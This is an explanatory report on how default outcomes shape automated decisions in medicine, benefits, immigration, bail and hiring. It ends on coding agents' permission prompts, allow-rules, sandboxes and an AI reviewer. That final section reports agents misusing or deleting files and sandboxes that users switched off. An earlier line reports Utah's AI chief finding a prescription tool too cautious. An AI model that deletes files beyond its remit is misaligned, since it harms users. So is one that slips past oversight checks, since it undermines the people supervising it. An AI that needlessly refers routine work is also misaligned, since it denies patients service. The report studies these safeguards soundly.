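The closest measure of missed cancers is the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening. That rate was 12% lower with AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI support was not worse by more than a set margin. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. If standard practice means two readings per scan, that implies about one scan in eight still got a second reading.

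Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so detecting more cancers is not always beneficial. The European panel thinks the benefit is real, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Yet AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women and reduced interval cancers by only 0.2 per 1,000. The next round of screening might have caught many of the others, and some may have been harmless. AI support did not lead to many more false alarms. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, clinics called back 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

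MASAI is reassuring after the experiments in which wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists, because it measured the net effect on ordinary patients. But it changed both the number of readers and the information they had, so it can't show how much each change contributed. A clinic that dropped the second reader but hid the AI's findings from the remaining reader might get worse results.

A clinic that copies the threshold also needs to know which version of the software it applies to. *Performance across different versions* compared an older and a newer version on past scans from Norway's screening programme. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would cut the share of these cancers going to a single reader from about 13% to 6.5% with the same threshold. Both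 versions gave the top score to roughly 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed, so more than half of those would still have gone to one reader.

### Renewing prescriptions without a doctor

Utah has gone further than MASAI by letting software complete some decisions without a clinician. In January 2026, a company called Doctronic began renewing prescriptions there under a regulatory sandbox, in which the state agrees not to enforce certain rules while a company tests a technology. A patient pays $4 and answers questions about the medicine, side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new medicine, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

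The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), removes the doctor in stages:

| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal | Afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

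Phase 1 is an approval rule. In phases 2 and 3 the doctor has no veto, because the prescription goes out before any doctor reviews it. The pharmacist is then the last person who can routinely stop a bad renewal. Pharmacists are told that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point.

When the software can't resolve a case, its default depends on the reason. If it can't match the name on the pill bottle to the patient, it declines the request and gives a support email address. If a pharmacy database shows a more recent prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor. Declining can be unsafe, because a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may stop taking them.

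The agreement refers to the first 250 patients, but Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. The agreement's drug list has at least nine categories, so the founders' version would mean at least 2,250 checks, which would be a much better test. With only 250 checks, an error that occurs once in 500 renewals has about a 61% chance of not appearing, and an error that affects only heart drugs could easily go unnoticed if most of the patients wanted allergy tablets.

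About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in a status update on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that the pilot was still in phase 1 and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely.

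Doctors were less comfortable with the pilot. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter that it had learned of the agreement late. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that by July the board wanted the pilot halted. That month, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the state had removed several medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, thought the software was too cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

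Evidence so far is limited. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports data that journalists obtained from the state. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the figures for the state. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern.

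The 97% is hard to interpret. The software passes some requests to doctors, so agreement on the rest may be high partly because it handles few requests itself. Doctors who see the AI's recommendation before giving their own may also agree with it too readily, as doctors did with faulty draft messages. Doctronic told Fortune that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, but according to the company's proposal, that earlier figure comes from treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations, not prescription renewals. In the same consultations, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's 81% of the time.

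A more basic objection is that the software may not get the information it needs. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require regular blood tests. The software asks patients whether they have had their tests, but according to a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted in Nonalgorithmic, public documents don't show that it can see the results, and "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A patient who hasn't been told about an abnormal result would look like a routine case.

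The state has a partial answer. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' health records, and compared the software with ordinary renewals. Doctronic's proposal notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. A fair test would therefore compare the AI with a busy doctor's actual renewals, not with a careful appointment. But a patient's own doctor can usually look up the blood tests, even if some doctors don't.

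The agreement also changes who is answerable. The state agreed not to enforce certain professional-conduct rules against a doctor who is only the named prescriber on an AI renewal and never deals with the patient. Like Omar in Dana's housing claim, that doctor can be named on a decision they never saw. The company carries malpractice insurance and patients keep their legal remedies, but Nonalgorithmic reports that the terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, which could make those remedies hard to use.

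The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with an option to extend it once by up to 12 more. In mid-November 2026, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available and reported that the company planned to expand to other states. Utah was expanding too, with new pilots covering prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, as Stevens (2026) reported that October in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

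### Denials that a doctor signs

Doctronic's software mostly approves cases or passes them on. The best-known disputes in health insurance are about refusals, where a doctor or another employee formally made the decision.

ProPublica's 2023 article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* described a system called PxDx, which compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which the insurer Cigna would pay. When they didn't match, the system prepared a denial, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

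Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that it didn't deny anyone care because the patients had already had the treatment. The last point is true, but a patient could still get the bill. Cigna could also argue that a doctor has little to add when a rule only compares two codes. But a code may be wrong, or the list may omit a legitimate reason for a test, and somebody has to open the file to find out.

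Patients sued Cigna in California. In 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their legal claims and allowed others to continue. At that stage a judge asks whether the alleged facts would break the law if they were true, so the ruling did not establish that Cigna had wrongly denied anyone's insurance claim.

UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The patients suing the company had Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. They accuse UnitedHealth of using a flawed AI program to deny them care, in a lawsuit that could cover thousands of people in 21 states (Payerchin, 2023, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*). They also allege that the company overrode their doctors and pressured employees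 to keep to the tool's estimates.

It also alleges a 90% error rate, a figure that has circulated widely online. That figure comes from the share of appealed denials that were reversed. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the share can't be read as the tool's error rate.

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions, and that staff use it as a guide to what help a patient may need but base coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the patients argue that the company broke its contract with them. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that the company has since had to hand over internal information. None of this settles whether the tool caused wrongful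 denials.

Both sides could be partly right. An employee may have the final say and still treat the estimate as the default result, especially if they have to explain any departure from it, as the recruiting director did. Internal records could help settle the question. If coverage usually ended on the predicted day, even for patients who were recovering unusually slowly, the estimate probably functioned as a limit. The company's account would be more plausible if the end dates varied with patients' progress.

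### What the rules require

California responded with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances and can't rely only on data about a group. It may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the patient's records and what their own doctor recommended.

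SB 1120 requires a doctor's review for denials but not for approvals. The law doesn't say how long the review must take. A doctor who signs a denial in 1.2 seconds can't have considered the patient's medical history, but it would be much harder to tell whether a doctor who took 90 seconds had done so. Enforcement therefore depends on what insurers record about each review.

SB 1120 would do little for the patients in the UnitedHealth case, because federal rules largely displace state law for Medicare Advantage, the private Medicare plans. Since 2024, those rules have required plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, and to have a physician or another suitable professional review a denial before issuing it. Plans may use an algorithm to assist, but they may not end someone's coverage based only on an estimate of the typical patient's stay.

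### Medicare's WISeR model

The federal government is also testing AI in traditional Medicare, which it runs itself. Traditional Medicare has seldom required prior authorization, meaning the insurer's approval before treatment. On January 1, 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) introduced it for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies review the requests and may use AI to do so.

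There is a reasonable case for prior authorization in traditional Medicare, which pays for each service and so gives doctors a reason to order more of them. Yaver (2026), a critic of the program, makes this argument in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* Health officials told Tahir (2026), for *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs. Some unnecessary procedures are also risky for patients.

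Prior authorization reverses the default. Previously, a doctor could treat a patient and Medicare would check the bill afterward. Now the doctor needs approval first, so a backlog leaves patients with neither treatment nor a decision they can appeal.

Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes two safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. But the companies' pay is calculated from requests that don't end in a paid claim, so they earn more when Medicare pays for less. The appeal rule offsets this only if people appeal. Let P be what a company earns from a denial, a the share of wrongful denials that patients appeal, and w the share of those appeals that they win. On average, a wrongful denial then earns the company:

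P × (1 − a × w)

If, hypothetically, a tenth of patients appeal their denials and 80% of them win, the company still keeps 92% of the money it saved by denying claims. Appeals would remove the incentive to deny completely only if every patient appealed and won. When the company's own clinicians review its denials, their employer loses money each time they approve a claim. They won't necessarily decide wrongly, but this conflict of interest makes their review a weaker check than it looks.

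Early on, between January and March, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the program, wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. The letters became public in October through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*). They contain a regulator's questions and demands, and no court has ruled on them.

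*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) summarizes an earlier release of about 1,000 pages, which includes reports of widespread delays, denials and harm to patients. The foundation wants stricter limits on automated government decisions, and people with bad experiences are more likely to complain, so the records can't show how common these problems are. They also don't show how much AI contributes to them. A new approval requirement with too few staff would cause delays with any software, and an AI system that approved clear cases immediately might shorten them. To separate the effect of AI from that of the requirement, the agency would need to know which denials began as AI recommendations and how often the reviewing clinicians changed the AI's recommendations.

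## What have defaults done in benefits, immigration, bail and hiring?

Some governments have changed a default while keeping much the same prediction behind it, so the effect of the default itself can be measured. Kentucky did this for bail in 2011, and US immigration officials did something close to it in 2017. The evidence is weaker for the benefits scandals in Australia and Michigan, because both governments introduced a faulty way of judging cases together with a default that let its results stand.

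### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earned each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services looked for past overpayments by comparing the income people had reported with tax office figures. If a recipient didn't supply better information, the department spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period it covered. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic and no AI.

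Averaging goes wrong when income is uneven. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, A$26,000 in total, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, when she earns nothing. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. She could get a debt notice even if she reported all her income correctly.

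Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the default result was a debt. Self-Employed Australia reproduces text in which a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, compared the scheme with the department's earlier practice. Compliance officers used to contact the recipient, examine the file and ask employers for information before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, recipients got an income figure and had to provide details that contradicted it. If they didn't, the department automatically raised a debt and they faced a 10% penalty.

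Changing that result was hard for the recipient. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that people often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. The department had the power to demand those documents itself. Someone who never saw the letter, or who had thrown away their payslips, was treated the same as someone who owed the money.

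Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, or roughly A$4,000 each. In November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based only on averaged income. The Federal Court found the averaging method unlawful that year, as reported by SBS. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission reported in July 2023 that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission advised raising benefits generally instead of creating a compensation scheme, which it thought would be too complex.

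Averaging gives wrong answers for people with uneven income whether a person or a system applies it, so the default doesn't explain all the errors. But the department had used averaging before with much less trouble. The legal magazine LSJ quotes the commission's finding that it was used "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", and alongside other information that made the answer more reliable. Robodebt was meant to apply it to more than 850,000 cases. An averaged figure can be a good reason to ask someone about their income, but Robodebt caused trouble by also using it as the answer when they didn't reply.

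This before-and-after comparison is rough because the number of cases, the evidence and the role of staff all changed at once. It can't show how many of the debts an officer with the old powers would have stopped.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency adopted the $52 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) under financial pressure. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3%, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan, 2024). From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS searched benefit claims for fraud, issued findings and imposed penalties. The state later acknowledged that no person had checked the system's conclusions, Bridge Michigan reports.

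The default result was therefore a finding of fraud and a fine, which in some cases ran to tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17 (2016). Only the accused person could change it, by appealing. That was hard for people who didn't know about the accusation or didn't understand it. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that in 2014 the agency failed to give people proper notice, so they couldn't appeal in time.

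Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives the best-known error count. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and when the state reviewed some of them, it found that 93% were wrong. Associated Press (2017) specifies that this rate is for cases the computer system decided, so it shouldn't be applied to all 53,633. An earlier figure of 92% comes from appeals, in which only 8% of fraud findings survived. Appeals can exaggerate an error rate, as in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, but the state's own review doesn't have that problem and found a similar rate.

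With so many errors, even a poor reviewer would have helped. If 930 of 1,000 findings were wrong, a reviewer who caught only 20% of the wrong findings and mistakenly rejected 5% of the correct ones would have cleared 186 innocent people and three or four guilty ones. Errors were also common, so reviewers wouldn't have missed them for lack of practice. Someone who carefully checked the first 20 files would have expected to find 18 or 19 mistakes, which should have been enough to stop the system in its first week. No review gate could have made such a bad model worth using, but one could have kept most of its findings from reaching anyone.

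The agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the findings. Claimants sued that year, and the state fought the case until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could receive damages. Michigan Public (2022) reports that the state then agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024.

Most of the people accused got none of this money, because the settlement covered only those whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after March 9, 2015. According to the AI Incident Database, about 40,000 people were accused and about 8,100 were eligible. The settlement averages under $2,500 per eligible person, before legal fees. A review gate would probably have cost less than the lawsuit, but the state would have had to pay for it in advance, when it was short of money.

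### A tool that asks for reasons only when staff say no

The UK Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to search case records and suggest what staff should do next. According to PPC Land, the tool began with a pilot in 2016, and its uses include preparing people's removal from the country and following up failed applications to the EU Settlement Scheme, which let EU citizens stay in Britain after Brexit.

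Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained internal documents about the tool, including user manuals, a training guide and an assessment of the risks to personal data. In its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, the group concludes from these documents that the design pushes officials towards accepting recommendations. For example, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one.

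The Home Office, however, says IPIC is "not an automated decision-making tool", in a reply quoted by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The department says a member of staff considers each recommendation and can accept or reject it, and that there are no targets for how many to accept. In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and another tool, which the Home Office uses when reviewing the electronic monitoring of migrants. Computer Weekly reports the group's claim that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

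Both descriptions could be accurate. Staff may be free to reject a recommendation and still find it easier to accept. The absence of targets removes one kind of pressure, but it doesn't make rejecting as easy as accepting. Asking staff to explain rejections also has a legitimate purpose, since the explanations help whoever maintains the rules find the bad ones.

IPIC's design is likely to raise acceptance because only rejections need an explanation, but the size of the effect has not been measured. Writing a sentence of explanation might take a minute, which could matter a lot to someone with a long queue and very little to someone with a short one. The manuals describe only the design. The Home Office could measure the effect by asking a random half of its staff to explain acceptances as well, then comparing how often each half rejects a recommendation.

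### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

Since 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used the Risk Classification Assessment to suggest whether to detain or release people it may deport. The system considers factors such as a person's criminal record and how likely they are to flee. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) was the first paper to publish its method.

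The Intercept (2020) reports that in 2015 ICE stopped the tool from recommending bond, where a person pays a deposit to go free. On June 5, 2017, ICE also removed release, so the tool could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. The Department of Homeland Security said, in a statement that Defense One (2018) printed, that the change brought the tool into line with President Trump's executive order on border security.

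Officers could still release people, as ICE itself said, according to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. If the tool's advice had been just one input among many, officers who wanted to release someone would have overridden it more often, and the number of releases would have stayed about the same.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice. An officer considering an override therefore had to account for the chance that a supervisor would reverse it, as well as the few clicks it took.

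The best evidence that the tool caused the drop is that releases fell suddenly. The executive order dated from January, more than four months earlier, and a general shift towards harsher enforcement would probably have reduced releases more gradually. But Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that ICE changed the tool's risk predictions at the same time, so some of the drop may have come from the new scores.

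The complaint also cites ICE's detention of more than 43,000 people without a criminal record in 2017, three times as many as the year before. This figure is weaker evidence about the tool, because the total also depends on whom ICE arrested, and the tool changed partway through the year. Hausman's comparison uses the share of decisions that ended in release, which a default would affect more directly.

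### Bail in Kentucky

After an arrest, a judge sets the terms for releasing the defendant before trial. With money bail, the defendant has to post money first, and those who can't pay stay in jail. In Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviews the defendant and then phones a judge, who decides within a few minutes.

From March 2011 to June 2013, the period Albright studied, officers used the same checklist of criminal history and personal circumstances to score each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again. A score of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high. At first, officers could choose whether to tell the judge the risk level, and there was no recommendation. Starting June 8, 2011, a new law required officers to give the risk level in the call and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk.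 A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The recommendation was far more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had set no money bail in only 32% of all cases. According to Albright, a cut-off that matched their existing practice would have been below 4 points instead of below 14. The checklist, which ranked defendants by risk, could have been used with either cut-off, and the legislature decided how much risk to accept.

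Albright compared about 131,000 cases before and after the law, using high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as a control group:

| Defendants | Released without money bail if there was no recommendation | Estimated increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 points |
| Close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 points |
| Minor charge and no risk factors at all | 66% | about 15 points |

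The first row may overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the law also made judges consider the risk level. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. The range in the second row accounts for this and amounts to an increase of 30% to 40%. The third row addresses the problem differently, by looking at defendants with a minor charge and a clean record. Judges could see without a checklist that these defendants were low risk, so the label "low risk" told them almost nothing new. Yet these defendants also became much more likely to go free without paying.

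#### Lowering the blame

If judges learned little about the defendants, something else must have changed their decisions. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame for a mistake. In the model, a judge sets money bail when:

chance of misconduct × blame for releasing the person > chance of detention × cost of detaining them

Here, misconduct means missing court or being arrested again, and the chance of detention is the chance that the defendant can't pay. The costs are harms to the judge, mainly to their reputation. Lenient mistakes are much more visible than harsh ones, because a person in jail can't show that they would have behaved well outside.

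If the right-hand side is 1 and the blame is 5, the judge sets money bail for anyone with more than a 20% chance of misconduct. If a recommendation from the legislature reduces the blame to 4, the threshold rises to 25%. Defendants with a 20% to 25% chance of misconduct now go free without paying, although the judge's view of them hasn't changed.

A recommendation can also increase blame. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Critics argued in part that the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment.

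The Kentucky data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the legislature wanted, or found it slightly easier not to give a reason. Either would produce the same increase. Albright's tests mainly rule out the possibility that judges learned something new about risk.

Elections provide better evidence on blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detention seems to have achieved little. Mistakes become more damaging to a judge as an election approaches, even though the algorithm's predictions are no more accurate than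 before. Judges may also be harsher in general when voters are paying attention, which would explain part of the pattern.

#### From bail decisions to jail cells

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the first study of the Kentucky law, found a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in the share of defendants released before trial. Both effects faded as judges returned to their old habits. Albright's data end two years after the law took effect, so they may miss some of this decline.

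American Constitution Society (2018) reports a similar pattern for reforms in Kentucky and Virginia. The tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants, but incarceration rates hardly changed. Judges also differed greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations, so a defendant's chance of benefiting from the default depended a good deal on which judge handled the case.

These results are compatible with Albright's. Some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and gone home anyway, so the default saved them money but not time in jail. Others may have remained in jail because their judge ignored the recommendation. Measuring only the judges' decisions would overestimate what the reform did for defendants, much as donor consent rates overstate the effect of opt-out rules on actual organ donations.

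Kentucky also tried a stronger default. Under a separate programme, the state automatically released some people arrested for low-level offences, with no bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) found that this reduced total hours in detention by 43%. The share of people who missed court rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, though the rise in rearrests could be due to chance. The programme covered less serious cases than the 2011 recommendation did, so the two effects aren't directly comparable. Automatic release probably had such a clear effect on time in jail partly because it didn't depend on persuading each judge. Its drawbacks were that more people missed court and no judge was there to notice unusual cases.

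### Candidates whom nobody reads about

In hiring, a default can give some applicants a human decision and others an automatic one. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, published its findings on automated recruitment in *Recruitment rewired* on March 31, 2026. The findings draw on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026.

The ICO's *Key findings* describe tools that score candidates early in the hiring process, using material such as written applications, personality games or interview transcripts. Employers use them mainly for jobs with many applicants and for graduates with little on their CVs yet, and reported faster hiring and better-prepared candidates in the final rounds.

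Most employers regarded the scores as advice because a manager chose who went through to the next stage, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* disagrees with many of them. In its case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open everyone's answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice starts with the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections fully automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

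A red candidate is therefore rejected by default. The manager can change that result, but doing so means reading a lot of applications. In one of the ICO's examples, a company has about 10,000 applicants for 100 places. At three minutes each, reading all the applications would take 500 hours. The employer may have little reason to do this if there are enough good candidates among the greens. A candidate wrongly scored red is still rejected, and the employer is unlikely to discover the mistake because it never sees how that person would have done.

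Many employers use a simpler filter, asking yes-or-no questions at the start, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. The software automatically removes anyone who gives the wrong answer, even by accident. The ICO doesn't count this as a decision, because the software only applies a fixed rule.

The ICO's evidence supports the claim that managers often leave low scores unexamined, but it is much weaker on the consequences. The employers volunteered, and the ICO didn't audit them. It looked at processes instead of outcomes, and nobody counted how many good candidates got low scores. The report also cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

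### What happens when the recommendations are biased

In an experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose job candidates for interview. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified and was included partly to hide the study's purpose.

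The "AI" was simulated, which let the researchers decide whom it favoured. In the moderate version, it preferred one group about as strongly as real language models had in a separate test. In the severe version, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Because participants had to choose three people, they always ended up with a majority of one group. These are the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner:

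| Recommendations | Share of AI recommendations favouring white candidates | Share of participants' choices favouring white candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate, towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe, towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. They resisted severe bias a little, but the flip rate was still 81 points (90% minus 9%), higher than the 72 points in the trial with data analysts. The recommendations were unrelated to the candidates' qualifications, so model accuracy can't explain why people followed them.

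The 90% figure is the share of rounds in which participants chose both white candidates and one of the other two. A white candidate therefore had about a 95% chance of an interview, while an equally qualified candidate from the other group had about a 55% chance. Without recommendations, both had about a 75% chance.

People who called the AI's recommendations poor still changed their choices considerably in some conditions, especially when the AI favoured candidates who weren't white. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand seemed to shift choices by about 13% towards candidates who didn't fit the stereotype. However, none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so the test merits further research but isn't yet an established remedy.

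Following a recommendation was a sensible way for participants to choose quickly among four equally good candidates. The participants were also members of the public recruited online, with no stake in the result. A manager who has to work with the new employee might look harder, and a recommendation might have less influence when one candidate is clearly better. But close calls are common in hiring, and bias is hardest to spot in them because each choice looks reasonable by itself and the pattern shows up only across many choices. Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington (2025) that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious".

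The experiment measured the effect of advice, since no candidate was already selected on the screen. In the red, amber and green system, a manager would get the same advice and also have to do extra work to depart from it, so the effect could well be larger.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may eventually produce evidence from real employers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants aged 40 and over are suing Workday, whose software many companies use to handle applications. They allege that its AI features score, sort and screen people in a way that disadvantages older applicants. They are claiming disparate impact, which means a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended that.

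In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action that other applicants could join. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the bar is low at this stage and that the court looks much more closely after the two sides exchange evidence. Applicants had until March 7, 2026, to join, according to Wiggins Childs (2026), one of the firms representing them.

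Since then, the judge has ruled mostly on which claims can continue, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. An order of March 6, 2026, attracted a lot of attention, but Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up its effect as "not much, carry on". Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Workday failed in June to have the claims under California law thrown out. In early July, the judge also refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

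The case could show how much depends on the settings. Midpage notes that some employers could switch the AI features on or off. If older applicants did worse only at employers that had them on, that would point to the software, provided the employers were otherwise similar. It would also help to know how often recruiters opened low-scoring applications and how often they invited those applicants to an interview. If they almost never did either, the score was in effect the decision, whatever the employer's policy on human review.

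## What happened when coding agents stopped asking for approval?

Coding agents such as Claude Code, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, can ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. Most requests are for harmless actions, such as running a test, but occasionally the action would delete a database or publish a password.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval during the work and that none relied on an AI model alone to judge whether an action was safe. In August, Anthropic came close to doing that by default in Claude Code. New sessions stopped asking the user about each command, and a second AI model now reviews the risky ones instead. Anthropic also published data on how well people had been reviewing.

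### Prompts, allow-rules, sandboxes and an automated check

A permission prompt shows the agent's next action, such as a command to delete a folder, and waits for the user to approve or reject it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network.

An allow-rule lets a coding agent run certain commands without asking for approval. A user who is tired of approving the same test can create one by choosing "don't ask again". The risk depends on how broad the rule is. Allowing one tool that formats code is fairly safe, but allowing any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files and send data.

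A sandbox is a closed-off area where an agent can work without reaching the rest of the computer. It limits damage without anyone having to judge each command, but real work often needs something outside it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that poorly fitting sandboxes played a part in 41. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate tests, and repeated offers to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox pushed users to switch it off. A sandbox also doesn't stop an agent from deleting the project files inside it.

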